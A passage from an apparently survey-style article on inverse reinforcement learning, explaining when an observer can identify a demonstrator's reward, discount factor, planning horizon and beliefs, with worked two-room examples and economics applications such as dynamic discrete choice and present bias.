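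The experimenter then offers a gamble in every other state s. One action keeps the demonstrator in s forever. The other leads permanently to the best state with probability q and to the worst state otherwise. If the demonstrator takes the gamble at q = 0.75 and refuses it at q = 0.5, s is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Each new value of q halves the remaining interval. A single environment can contain a gamble for every state.

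The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the accuracy required. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the searches for the best and worst states take 7 environments each, and the gambles take another 7. The gambles, like payment in lottery tickets, work only if the demonstrator treats probabilities correctly.

### Choosing from a limited set of environments

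Real experimenters have less control. A psychologist can move the walls of a mouse's maze, but cannot make a single step carry the mouse from one corner to the opposite one. For such cases, Amin and Singh propose a greedy method. Each observed policy rules out some rewards, so the experimenter picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of those that remain, whatever the demonstrator does there. They prove that this method can nearly match the guarantee of the best possible strategy if it is allowed more experiments by a logarithmic factor.

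Tests of the rule used simulated 10×10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many versions of standard IRL had an error of more than 5 on its worst square. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy rule, the largest error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of picking mazes at random. The greedy rule needed only 16 mazes to reach 0.97. Random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because they kept producing information that the demonstrator's earlier behaviour had already provided.

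Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, choose environments for a teacher who already knows the reward and wants a machine to infer it. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to a goal and contact with lava. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the weights ambiguous if a second environment allows combinations of features that the first does not.

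The method repeatedly adds the environment that supplies the most new constraints on the weights. In simulations with 50 small gridworlds, 10 of them held out for testing, demonstrations from about four environments were enough for the machine to act optimally in the held-out ones. An observer who doesn't know the reward can't use this method directly, because it requires knowing in advance what the demonstrator would do in each environment. But the result suggests that a few well-chosen environments can be enough.

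### One free number per state

A demonstrator who sometimes takes the worse action reveals more about its reward than one who never does. Under the entropy-regularised planner, an observer who knows the temperature can calculate the difference between two actions' Q-values from their log-odds. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains unknown about the reward when the observer also knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

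Let v(s) be the soft value of state s, meaning the smoothed maximum of its soft Q-values. The softmax rule implies that λ log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − v(s). Substituting the definition of Q_soft and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The observer knows every term on the right-hand side except v. Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that v can assign any numbers to the states. For each choice of v, the formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy and has v as its soft values. Every reward that produces the policy has this form.

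One number per state therefore remains undetermined. On a grid with 100 open squares and five actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy provides only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each square add up to one, so 100 are left over.

This is the shaping ambiguity. Under the formula, the observer can raise the reward for being in a state and lower the reward for getting there, so that the changes in present reward and future value cancel out. In the bridge example, the demonstrator can behave the same way whether the crossing or the destination is the pleasant part.

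If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s), which depends only on how often the demonstrator takes each action. This is a softer version of the degenerate reward r_π, but it fits the correct planner instead of a greedy one. An observer who knows the planner can therefore still mistake the demonstrator's habits for its preferences.

### Two rooms and a door

The formula includes the transition probabilities, so a change to the reward that leaves the demonstrator's policy the same in one environment may alter it in another. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if adding a constant to the reward is the only change that leaves the policy the same in both. Their Theorem 2 states that an observer who sees the demonstrator's policy in two such environments can identify the reward up to a constant.

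Suppose a demonstrator can either stay in its current room or switch between two rooms, A and B, with γ = 0.9. Staying always works in both environments. Switching always works in environment 1, but in environment 2 it fails half the time and leaves the demonstrator in the same room. Let v be 0 in room A and 1 in room B. For each environment, the table shows v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′), the change to the reward for this v that cannot be detected from behaviour in that environment.

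| Action | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Switch from A | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Switch from B | 1 | 0.55 |

Suppose that λ = 1 and that the demonstrator picks each action half the time in environment 1. They may have no preferences, with every reward zero, or their rewards may be those in the first column of numbers. In the second case, trying to leave A lowers their immediate reward by 0.9 but takes them to a room whose value is higher by 1 at the next step, and the two effects cancel exactly.

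In environment 2, the immediate loss from trying to leave A and the expected later gain no longer cancel. The demonstrator with no preferences still picks each action half the time. The other demonstrator loses 0.9 each time it tries to leave A, and the attempt succeeds only half the time. Room B's advantage has grown to about 1.8, because this demonstrator can now collect 1 for trying to leave B and sometimes still be there to try again. The expected later gain from trying to leave A is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.8, or about 0.82, which is slightly less than the immediate loss of 0.9. This demonstrator chooses to stay in A 52 per cent of the time, so with enough data the observer can tell the two apart.

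A different v for environment 2 might conceivably hide the same change. To rule this out, the observer has to consider every pair of functions, v¹ for environment 1 and v² for environment 2, and ask which pairs make the same change to the reward. For staying, 0.1 × v¹ must equal 0.1 × v² in each room, so v¹ and v² are the same function v. For switching from A,

v(A) − 0.9 v(B) = v(A) − 0.45 v(A) − 0.45 v(B)

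which holds only if v(A) = v(B). Switching from B gives the same condition. Only constants are invisible in both environments, so the observer can identify the reward up to a constant.

### A test for any two environments

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a test that a computer can run. Both policies come from the same reward, so the formula from Theorem 1 must give the same r(s,a) in both environments. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action:

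v¹(s) − γ₁ Σ T¹(s′|s,a) v¹(s′) − v²(s) + γ₂ Σ T²(s′|s,a) v²(s′) = λ log π²(a|s) − λ log π¹(a|s)

There are 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. The rank of the coefficient matrix on the left is the number of independent equations. It can never reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward shifts v¹ and v² without changing either policy. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, this is the only ambiguity, and the observer can find v¹, and hence the reward, up to a constant. If the rank is lower, v¹ and v² can also change in a way that satisfies the equations but alters the reward by more than a constant. A rank of 2|S| − 1 is therefore necessary and sufficient for identifying the reward up to a constant, and Rolland and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the condition given by Cao and colleagues.

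There are four unknowns in the two rooms. One degree of freedom remains, so the rank is 3, as required. If the observer watches environment 1 again instead, the equations imply only that v¹ and v² are equal. The values of v in the two rooms both remain free, so the rank is 2 and the observer learns nothing about the reward from the second set of observations.

Environments do not need to differ in any special way to pass. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 problems with 18 states, 5 actions and random transition probabilities, and all of them passed. Two versions of a 100-square grid, in which moves went in an unintended direction at different rates, also passed.

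Both theorems assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on the next state s′. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that if the reward can also depend on s′, adding v(s) − γv(s′) to it leaves optimal behaviour the same under all dynamics with discount factor γ. The same is true of an entropy-regularised demonstrator's behaviour. In the two rooms, suppose that successfully moving from A to B gives a reward of −0.9, successfully moving from B to A gives 1, and starting and ending a step in B gives 0.1. This demonstrator picks each action half the time however often the door sticks. An observer who relies on the rank test therefore needs reason to think that the person's reward depends on the attempt rather than the outcome.

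### When one environment is enough

If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state, a single environment may be enough. In environment 1, an invisible change would then have to be the same for staying and switching. In room A, v(A) − 0.9 v(A) would have to equal v(A) − 0.9 v(B), so v(A) = v(B), and the only invisible changes are those that add a constant to the reward. Amin and Singh needed many environments for the same kind of reward because their demonstrator never makes mistakes, so its choices never show how much better one option is than another.

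Cao and colleagues give a general condition for identifying rewards that depend only on the state. When each action has only one possible outcome, the condition depends on which states are linked, where two states are linked if the demonstrator could reach either one in a single step from the same starting state. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states. The condition fails for somebody whose shifts alternate between day and night whatever they do, because they never have a choice between a day state and a night state.

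An observer can also compare two people with different levels of patience instead of two environments. Rolland and colleagues show that if the two people share a reward and an environment but have different, known discount factors, the observer can identify even a reward that depends on actions. This holds under the same condition that applies to one person with a state-only reward. The less patient person's choices depend more on present reward, which helps the observer separate present reward from future value.

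A deadline can also help an observer identify the reward. At the last step, only the immediate reward and the value of finishing in each state matter. With more time left, later rewards matter too, so the demonstrator's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches even though the reward does not. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kuno Kim and colleagues, prove that an observer who knows the value of finishing in each state can often identify the reward from these changes. When each action has only one possible outcome, the observer can do so if the demonstrator can stay in the starting state and has at least one more step than they need to reach the furthest state.

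### What the demonstrator cannot influence

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments the observer sees. Suppose a commuter's state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what they do. A general dislike of rain makes every option on a wet day worse by the same amount, so it never affects a choice. The observer can learn whether rain makes the commuter prefer the bus to the bicycle, but not how much they mind the rain itself.

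Rolland and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator cannot affect the weather, its behaviour cannot reveal a fixed penalty on rain, even when the weather follows a different pattern in each environment. A function v that depends only on the weather changes the reward by the same amount for every action, and for any fixed penalty and any weather pattern, some such v produces exactly that penalty. The omnipotent experimenter in Amin and Singh's paper avoids this problem because they can give the demonstrator control over everything, including the weather.

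A route planner doesn't need an estimate of how much the commuter minds rain, but an assistant that helps them choose a city to live in needs one.

Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition for when an incompletely identified reward is good enough for a new environment. If watching the demonstrator there could not narrow down the reward any further, then every reward that fits the earlier behaviour leads to the right policy in the new environment. Otherwise, at least one of those rewards leads to a worse policy. The observer can check this condition by comparing ranks, without seeing any behaviour in the new environment.

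Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a grid with wind. The state includes the wind's direction, and the wind pushes the demonstrator one square at every step. The demonstrators had the same reward but faced different wind patterns. After four demonstrators, adding more gave no further information, and the inferred reward still differed from the true one by more than a constant. Yet a policy trained on the inferred reward was optimal under a new wind pattern. They conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed is linked to the number of directions the wind can take.

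Their other example is a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons beyond its control. With 400 states, identifying the reward up to a constant would require a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. The inferred reward still gave the right policy when productivity was far more volatile than in either of the observed environments. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the observer could identify it exactly, including the constant, because no weighted sum of these three quantities is the same in every state.

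### Estimated dynamics and limited data

The rank test requires exact transition probabilities, but observers usually must estimate them. Tiny errors in the estimates can change the rank. Suppose the observer watches environment 1 twice and estimates that switching works 99.9 per cent of the time on the first occasion and 99.8 per cent on the second. With these estimates the rank is 3, and the observer wrongly concludes that the reward is identifiable.

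Rolland and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Let σ be the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, and let ε bound the error in each estimated transition matrix. The true matrix is certain to have the required rank if

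σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

where |A| is the number of actions. In the two rooms with a sticking door, σ is about 0.042, so the test tolerates an ε of up to 0.023. If the observer misjudges how often the door works by the same amount in both rooms, that is an error of about 1.2 percentage points. The test is cautious, since the rank would really fall only if the door worked equally often in both environments. Estimating the transition probabilities to within ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε².

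Passing the test guarantees an answer only if the observer has unlimited data about the demonstrator. In environment 2, the observer had to distinguish a demonstrator who stays in A 52 per cent of the time from one who stays 50 per cent of the time. That difference reaches two standard errors after about 2,400 choices. If the door worked 99 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the rank would still be 3, but the two demonstrators would differ by only 0.02 percentage points, and the observer would need about 19 million choices.

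Cao and colleagues suggest anticipating this problem by dividing the matrix's largest singular value by its second smallest. The larger this ratio, the more small errors distort the inferred reward. The ratio is about 51 when the door works half the time and about 4,000 when it works 99 per cent of the time. An observer who can choose the environments should therefore look for large differences between them, as well as a matrix of the right rank.

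Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study demonstrations from a single environment with a time limit and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes about four times as many demonstrations. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better when the dynamics are deterministic and the assumed model is right.

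Their measure of error counts each direction in the space of weights according to how much it affects the demonstrator's behaviour, so a combination of weights with no effect on behaviour doesn't count. The estimate can therefore converge quickly by this measure while an aspect of the reward that only another environment would reveal remains completely unknown.

### Knowing the reward of one action

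Observers can also do without a second environment if they already know part of the reward. Suppose they know r(s,a₀) for one action a₀ in every state. Theorem 1 then gives one equation for each state:

v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a₀) v(s′) = r(s,a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s)

There are as many equations as unknowns, and they have exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. Solving them gives v, and the formula then gives the reward for every other action. The reward is determined exactly, with no free constant, even if some variables are beyond the demonstrator's control, because the observer knows the reward of a₀ in every kind of weather. The same argument works if the observer knows the average reward of some fixed policy in each state, instead of the reward of one action.

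*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) calls this the anchor-action assumption and traces it to a 2002 result by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. The anchor is often an action that amounts to doing nothing. For example, an economist studying when firms enter a market might set the reward for staying out to zero.

This assumes that doing nothing is equally good in every state, so it is more than a harmless choice of zero point. Suppose the demonstrator picks each action half the time in environment 1, and the observer assumes that staying has a reward of 0 in both rooms. The equations then imply that switching also has a reward of 0. If the reward for staying in B is really 0.1, the true rewards for switching are −0.9 from A and 1 from B. An error of 0.1 in the reward for staying in B therefore causes an error of 1 in the reward for switching from B, because somebody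 who stays in B collects 0.1 at every step, which adds up to 1 at γ = 0.9. The demonstrator's behaviour in environment 1 would not reveal the mistake.

Asking people to compare whole routes can also help pin down v. An invisible change to the reward raises the expected total from any starting state s by exactly v(s), because the later additions and subtractions cancel. Comparing two routes can therefore reveal v only if they start from different states. This fits a proof by Larian and colleagues that unlimited comparisons between any two routes narrow down the reward further than unlimited demonstrations, which only show that a route is better than others from the same start. When they allowed just five pieces of feedback, demonstrations were more informative, because each one rules out many alternatives at once.

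### Why more environments can't identify the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann hold that observing a person in more environments does not overcome their impossibility result. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify the reward. The two claims are compatible because Cao and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the planner, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann do not make.

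The rank test depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so an observer can run it before seeing any behaviour. It shows that the reward would be identifiable if the demonstrator planned in the assumed way, but it gives no evidence that they do. If the demonstrator in the two rooms has a negative temperature, the rank is still 3 and the data still fit perfectly, but the observer becomes certain that the demonstrator wants the opposite of what they actually want. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if other functions of the policy replace entropy, but the observer has to know which function is correct.

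Extra environments can expose some wrong assumptions about the planner. In a single environment, Theorem 1 supplies a reward for every policy that gives each action some chance, so no such policy can contradict the assumed planner. With two environments, there may be no reward that fits both policies. In the two rooms, the log-odds of staying in A plus the log-odds of staying in B must be the same in both environments, because the value of reaching the other room counts positively in one and negatively in the other, and cancels out. If somebody stays half the time in both rooms in environment 1 but, discouraged by the sticking door, stays 60 per cent of the time in both rooms in environment 2, no reward makes an entropy-regularised planner produce this behaviour, and the observer can reject the planner.

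A relabelled planner passes every check of this kind, since it produces the same policy as the true planner in every environment. Kang proves that two well-known models of choice are equivalent in the same way. In the first, the demonstrator chooses at random according to the entropy-regularised rule. In the second, common in economics, the demonstrator always takes the best option, but their wants shift slightly at each step for reasons the observer can't see. If these shifts follow a particular bell-like distribution, the two models predict identical behaviour under any dynamics. They can still imply different ways to help. If a person picks A over B 88 per cent of the time, a helper who always gives them A is always right if the choices of B are random mistakes, but wrong 12 per cent of the time if the person's wants shift and they really do prefer B on those occasions.

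## When the planner has a few unknown parameters

Armstrong and Mindermann let the demonstrator have any planner, while the theorems on varied environments assume a single planner that the observer knows. Most applied work lies between these extremes. The observer assumes a general form for the planner, such as the softmax rule with exponential discounting, but leaves a few parameters unknown. These may be the temperature, the discount factor, the number of steps the demonstrator looks ahead, or how often they expect a door to stick.

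Behaviour in several environments often supplies more equations than are needed to find the reward, but a spare equation helps find an unknown planner parameter only if that parameter appears in it. In the two rooms with the sticking door, the demonstrator's behaviour provides four numbers, one for each room in each environment. The reward has three unknowns once we ignore the added constant, which leaves one spare equation. That equation requires the log-odds of staying in A plus the log-odds of staying in B to be the same in both environments. It holds at every temperature and discount factor, so it can't help the observer find either.

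### Temperature

Multiplying the temperature and every reward by the same positive number leaves the demonstrator's behavior unchanged in every environment, so varying the tasks cannot separate the temperature from the scale of the rewards.

One known reward difference is enough to determine λ if the behaviour already determines the rest of the reward. An observer who knows that γ = 0.9 and sees both versions of the two rooms can identify r/λ up to a constant. Switching from B is worth λ more than staying in A. If the observer learns that this difference is worth two dollars to the demonstrator, then λ is two dollars, and the observer can calculate every other reward difference.

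The same fact would not help an observer who had seen only environment 1. The demonstrator chooses evenly there, and because of the shaping ambiguity, every λ has some reward that fits those choices and includes the required two-dollar difference. One-step choices avoid this problem because they have no future value to trade against the present, so a simple choice between two payments works well as a calibration task.

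When no difference is known, researchers usually set λ to 1, which measures a person's wants in units of that person's own noise. This can make comparisons between people misleading. If two people want the same things equally but one's choices are twice as noisy, that person will appear to want everything half as much.

### The discount factor

Since the 1980s, economists in a field called dynamic discrete choice have inferred what people want from their sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust, who survey this field alongside IRL, explain that economists mainly want to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, with too little variation to show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners want from choices made under the high tax, then simulated the alternatives. They found that a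 lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Predictions like this depend on how patient people are, which cannot be inferred from choices alone. Rust proved in 1994 that the discount factor γ is not identifiable without further restrictions, and Magnac and Thesmar extended the result in 2002. This follows from the previous section's formula: once the observer fixes the reward of one anchor action, every value of γ gives exactly one v and therefore exactly one reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. Economists therefore commonly assume a plausible value for γ, such as 0.95.

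A second environment may not help. In the two rooms, both of these rewards produce even choices in environment 1 and a 52 per cent chance of staying in A in environment 2:

| Action | Reward if γ = 0.9 | Reward if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Switch from A | −0.90 | −0.25 |
| Switch from B | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Every γ strictly between 0 and 1 has a reward that fits equally well. The choice of γ matters because the penalty for trying to leave A is nine times the reward for a step in B at γ = 0.9, but equal to it at γ = 0.5. A third environment, in which the door works only one time in ten, settles the question here, because the patient demonstrator stays in A 60 per cent of the time and the impatient one 55 per cent.

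Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, found a similar pattern with several experts in one environment. The experts share a reward but differ in patience, represented by their discount factors, as doctors may differ in how soon they try to take a patient off a ventilator. Rolland and colleagues had shown that an observer can identify the reward from two such experts if both discount factors are known. Yao and colleagues treated these as unknown and tried every combination in steps of 0.01.

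In a toy environment with two experts, every pair of discount factors fitted the experts' behaviour, each with its own reward. About 40 per cent of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, both in this environment and in two others. Rawat and Rust cite the paper as showing that different horizons identify both the reward and the discount factors. That claim is stronger than the evidence, which comes from a search of three small simulated environments rather than a proof.

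### Changing the future but not the present

Economists often look for an exclusion restriction, meaning something that changes an action's later consequences without changing its immediate reward. If people respond to it, they must care about the future.

In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) discuss an example from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Under one schedule, patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient who looks ahead cuts back as they approach the $2,510 line, while one who ignores the future changes nothing until they cross it. If a drug does a patient as much good when their spending has reached $2,400 as when it was $1,000, any difference in buying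 between those two points must come from concern about later costs.

To turn this into an equation, suppose that λ = 1 and that an anchor action a₀ has zero reward in every state. Let x and y be two states in which action a has the same immediate reward, and let ℓ(x) and ℓ(y) be the log-odds of choosing a over a₀ in each. Then

ℓ(x) − ℓ(y) = γ Σ [T(s′|x,a) − T(s′|x,a₀) − T(s′|y,a) + T(s′|y,a₀)] v(s′)

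The left side is the response the observer sees. On the right, the sum measures how much more the choice matters for the future in x than in y, and γ is the weight the demonstrator gives to the future. For any γ, the observer can calculate the soft values v from the anchor action, so γ is the only unknown.

This equation can have several solutions, because v also changes with γ. One exclusion restriction therefore may not determine the discount factor, although many economists concluded from the equation that it did. Someone who cares little about a large difference in the future can respond exactly as much as someone who cares a lot about a small one. In one of Abbring and Daljord's numerical examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. A reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of its value at 0.95 and 0.002 per cent at 0.34.

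They prove that, under mild conditions, only finitely many discount factors fit, apart from values very close to 1. The discount factor is unique if taking the anchor action at the next step would erase all later effects of the present choice. Replacing a machine is such an action, because a firm that replaces its machine tomorrow will have a new one whether or not it also replaces it today. In other cases the observer can use several exclusion restrictions, since the true discount factor must satisfy all of them. If no discount factor does, some assumption is wrong.

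Magnac and Thesmar had already proved that a different restriction gives a unique answer. However, their restriction equates the difference in value between two courses of action, which start with different choices and then both continue with the anchor action followed by optimal behaviour. Abbring and Daljord point out that this restriction is hard to justify in practice, and that applied papers often cite the result as if it were about immediate rewards. Other papers, including *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), restrict the shape of the reward function instead.

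All these results also assume the observer knows how noise enters the demonstrator's choices. If the observer assumes almost nothing about the distribution of the noise, every discount factor from 0 to 1 is possible again. The softmax rule therefore accounts for some of the narrowing that seems to come from the exclusion restriction.

A study of margarine purchases shows how odd the estimates can be. Shoppers grow loyal to the brand they last bought, so a forward-looking shopper should hesitate to become loyal to an expensive one. The prices of rival brands help to predict future prices but shouldn't affect the immediate reward of buying a given brand at a given price. Daljord, Dubé and Kong used this restriction in 2020 and estimated a discount factor of 0.41 per week, at which a benefit four weeks away counts for less than 3 per cent of its value. Few people can be that impatient about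 everything, so the estimate may mostly reflect how little thought shoppers give to margarine.

### When impatience depends on the delay

Exponential discounting shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every extra step of delay. Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically instead, as do some of Shah and colleagues' simulated demonstrators. A common formula for hyperbolic discounting gives a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1 + kd), where k is a constant.

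Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a reward worth 1 now and a reward worth R after d steps. With λ = 1, the log-odds of waiting are the discounted value of R, minus 1. The table compares a hyperbolic demonstrator (k = 1, R = 4) with an exponential one (γ = 2/3, R = 3).

| Delay d | Hyperbolic: chance of waiting | Exponential: chance of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 58% | 58% |
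| 3 | 50% | 47% |
| 10 | 35% | 28% |

An observer who offers only delays of one and two steps can't tell these people apart, however often the choices are repeated. The observer also can't tell whether the later reward is worth 4 or 3, which matters to a helper who could provide something worth 3.5 instead. At a delay of three steps, the observer needs about 2,500 choices for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Longer delays make the difference easier to detect, and at ten steps the gap reaches two standard errors after about 200 choices.

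Delaying both rewards gives a more informative test. When the hyperbolic demonstrator is offered 1 now or 4 after four steps, they wait 45 per cent of the time. When both rewards are delayed by a further five steps, they choose the later one 56 per cent of the time. No exponential demonstrator shows this switch, which economists call a preference reversal, because the extra delay multiplies both values by the same number.

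To simplify the mathematics, economists often replace the hyperbolic curve with two numbers. A reward d steps away has the weight βδ^d, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, which is at most 1, is an extra penalty on every reward that is not immediate. The penalty applies again at each step, so the person keeps changing their mind as later rewards become immediate.

Hanming Fang and Yang Wang used such a model in 2015 to study women's decisions about mammograms. It had a third unknown, the present bias that people expect to have in future, since people may be biased without realising it. Fang and Wang stated a theorem that exclusion restrictions identify all three unknowns for "almost all" data sets.

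Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that the theorem is empty. The model has more equations than unknowns, so an arbitrary data set will almost never satisfy all the equations. The data sets that the model can generate are therefore a vanishing share of all conceivable ones, and a statement about "almost all" data sets may not apply to any that the model can generate.

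The comment's simplest example has two unknown numbers and three measurements, each equal to the sum of the unknowns. These measurements cannot determine the two numbers separately, yet the model counts as identified in Fang and Wang's sense. The comment shows that the theorem gives no reason to think the mammogram model is identifiable, but it does not prove that the model is unidentifiable.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) later proved a narrower result in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. If the demonstrator correctly foresees their own present bias, two exclusion restrictions normally leave only finitely many possible pairs of β and δ.

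The data may still provide little evidence about which pair of β and δ is right. In a three-period problem, a person in the second period weighs the last period by βδ, so their choices reveal only the product. A choice in the first period also depends on βδ², the only term that would change if β and δ were swapped. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates of β and δ were scattered along the curve where their product is 0.4. Fitting ordinary exponential discounting to the same kind of data gave a discount factor of 0.40.

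A helper who regards present bias as a mistake would want to plan with δ alone. A reward five steps away would then count for 3 per cent of its value if β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, but 33 per cent if β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, even though the product βδ is the same. Abbring and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for preference reversals more directly. They suggest studying people who limit their own future choices, for example by locking up their savings.

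### Knowing the bias is not enough

An observer who knows the discount function exactly still has to decide how the demonstrator handles their changes of mind. Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrate this with a gym example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan to join and then exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

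A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't exercise, so they never buy the membership. All three have the same reward and the same discount function. An observer who assumed exponential discounting might conclude that the naive person enjoys buying memberships.

Skalse and Abate's main results are about inferring the reward in environments that always end after a limited number of steps, from demonstrators who follow a softmax version of one of these three planners. In nearly all such environments, an observer who has unlimited data and knows the demonstrator's planner still cannot distinguish between some rewards that call for different behaviour under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential planner gives the next step the same weight as the demonstrator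 does, and even then the problem can return at longer delays.

The reason is the shaping ambiguity. Suppose an option brings a reward of y now and x at the next step, and the demonstrator weights the next step by 1/2. Their choices reveal only y + x/2, which equals 1 whether the option brings 1 now and nothing later or nothing now and 2 later. A helper who uses the same weight doesn't need to tell these cases apart. A more patient helper, with γ = 0.9, would value the option at 1 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, and so couldn't tell whether it beats an alternative worth 1.5 now. Correcting the demonstrator's impatience therefore takes more information about the reward than imitating it does.

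A second environment could supply that information, for example by delivering x only half the time. Skalse and Abate analyse one environment at a time, so their result does not rule this out. They also note that few IRL papers allow hyperbolic discounting. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, is an exception, and it also lets the demonstrator have false beliefs.

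### How far ahead the demonstrator plans

A person may ignore a distant reward because they don't care about it or because they haven't worked out how to reach it, and advice helps only in the second case.

The simplest model of limited planning counts rewards in full up to n steps away and ignores everything beyond. Suppose the choice is again between 1 now and R = 2 later, with λ = 1 and n = 2. The demonstrator waits 73 per cent of the time at delays of one and two steps, and 27 per cent of the time at three. An observer can infer n from this sudden drop, which no exponential discounter would produce. An observer who tried only the two shorter delays would learn only that n is at least 2.

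An observer can't learn the size of a reward from choices made when it lies beyond the person's planning horizon. At a delay of three steps, this person waits 27 per cent of the time whether R is 2 or 100. To learn R, the observer has to shorten the delay until the reward is within the horizon.

Planning can be hard for reasons other than distance. Jacob and colleagues describe an agent in a maze that heads for an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, though not longer, the agent goes to the blue star. An optimal planner would not behave in both ways, whatever the rewards for the two stars. The softmax rule cannot explain the change either, because it depends on the value of each route rather than the effort of finding it. An observer who knows that the agent's search is limited can infer that it prefers orange,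 and could help by giving it a hint at the start.

Their method treats the length of the search as unknown, so it has to compute how well each possible number of rounds would explain the behaviour. This could be very slow, so they use procedures that can stop after any round and still return an answer. One long run then also gives the predictions for every smaller number of rounds.

In a test on simulated mazes with five exits, Jacob and colleagues gave five agents search budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Their method recovered the budgets almost perfectly. A softmax model fitted to the same agents gave temperatures that did not differ significantly. The method predicted the agents' next moves correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the softmax model.

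This was a favourable test, because the simulated agents used exactly the search procedure that the method assumes. Some prediction errors still remained, and Jacob and colleagues attribute them to errors in the inferred rewards of the exits. So the observer can learn the planner's one unknown parameter almost exactly and still be wrong about parts of the reward.

They also applied the method to people playing chess and a game in which one player describes a colour for another to pick out. The method predicted behaviour at least as well as softmax models. The players' true budgets are unknown, but the inferred budgets correlated with skill and task difficulty. Because both games have a known aim, these experiments test whether the method can measure planning but don't show whether it can discover what people want.

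### What the demonstrator believes

So far in this section, the demonstrator has known the true transition probabilities. Real people plan with the probabilities they believe are true, and a false belief can look just like an unusual preference.

Suppose a person can take a safe reward of 1 or gamble on a prize worth 4 to them. The gamble succeeds a quarter of the time, but the person thinks it succeeds half the time. With λ = 1, their log-odds of gambling are 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, so they gamble 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the person knows the true odds will solve 0.25 × R − 1 = 1 and conclude that the prize is worth 8 to them, mistaking overconfidence for a stronger desire for the prize. A helper who relies on this estimate will value the gamble at 0.25 × 8 = 2 and take it on the person's behalf. The gamble is actually worth 1, the same as the safe reward, so the helper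 takes a risk without increasing the expected reward.

Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It allows the observer to estimate the transition probabilities from data and use them as the demonstrator's beliefs.

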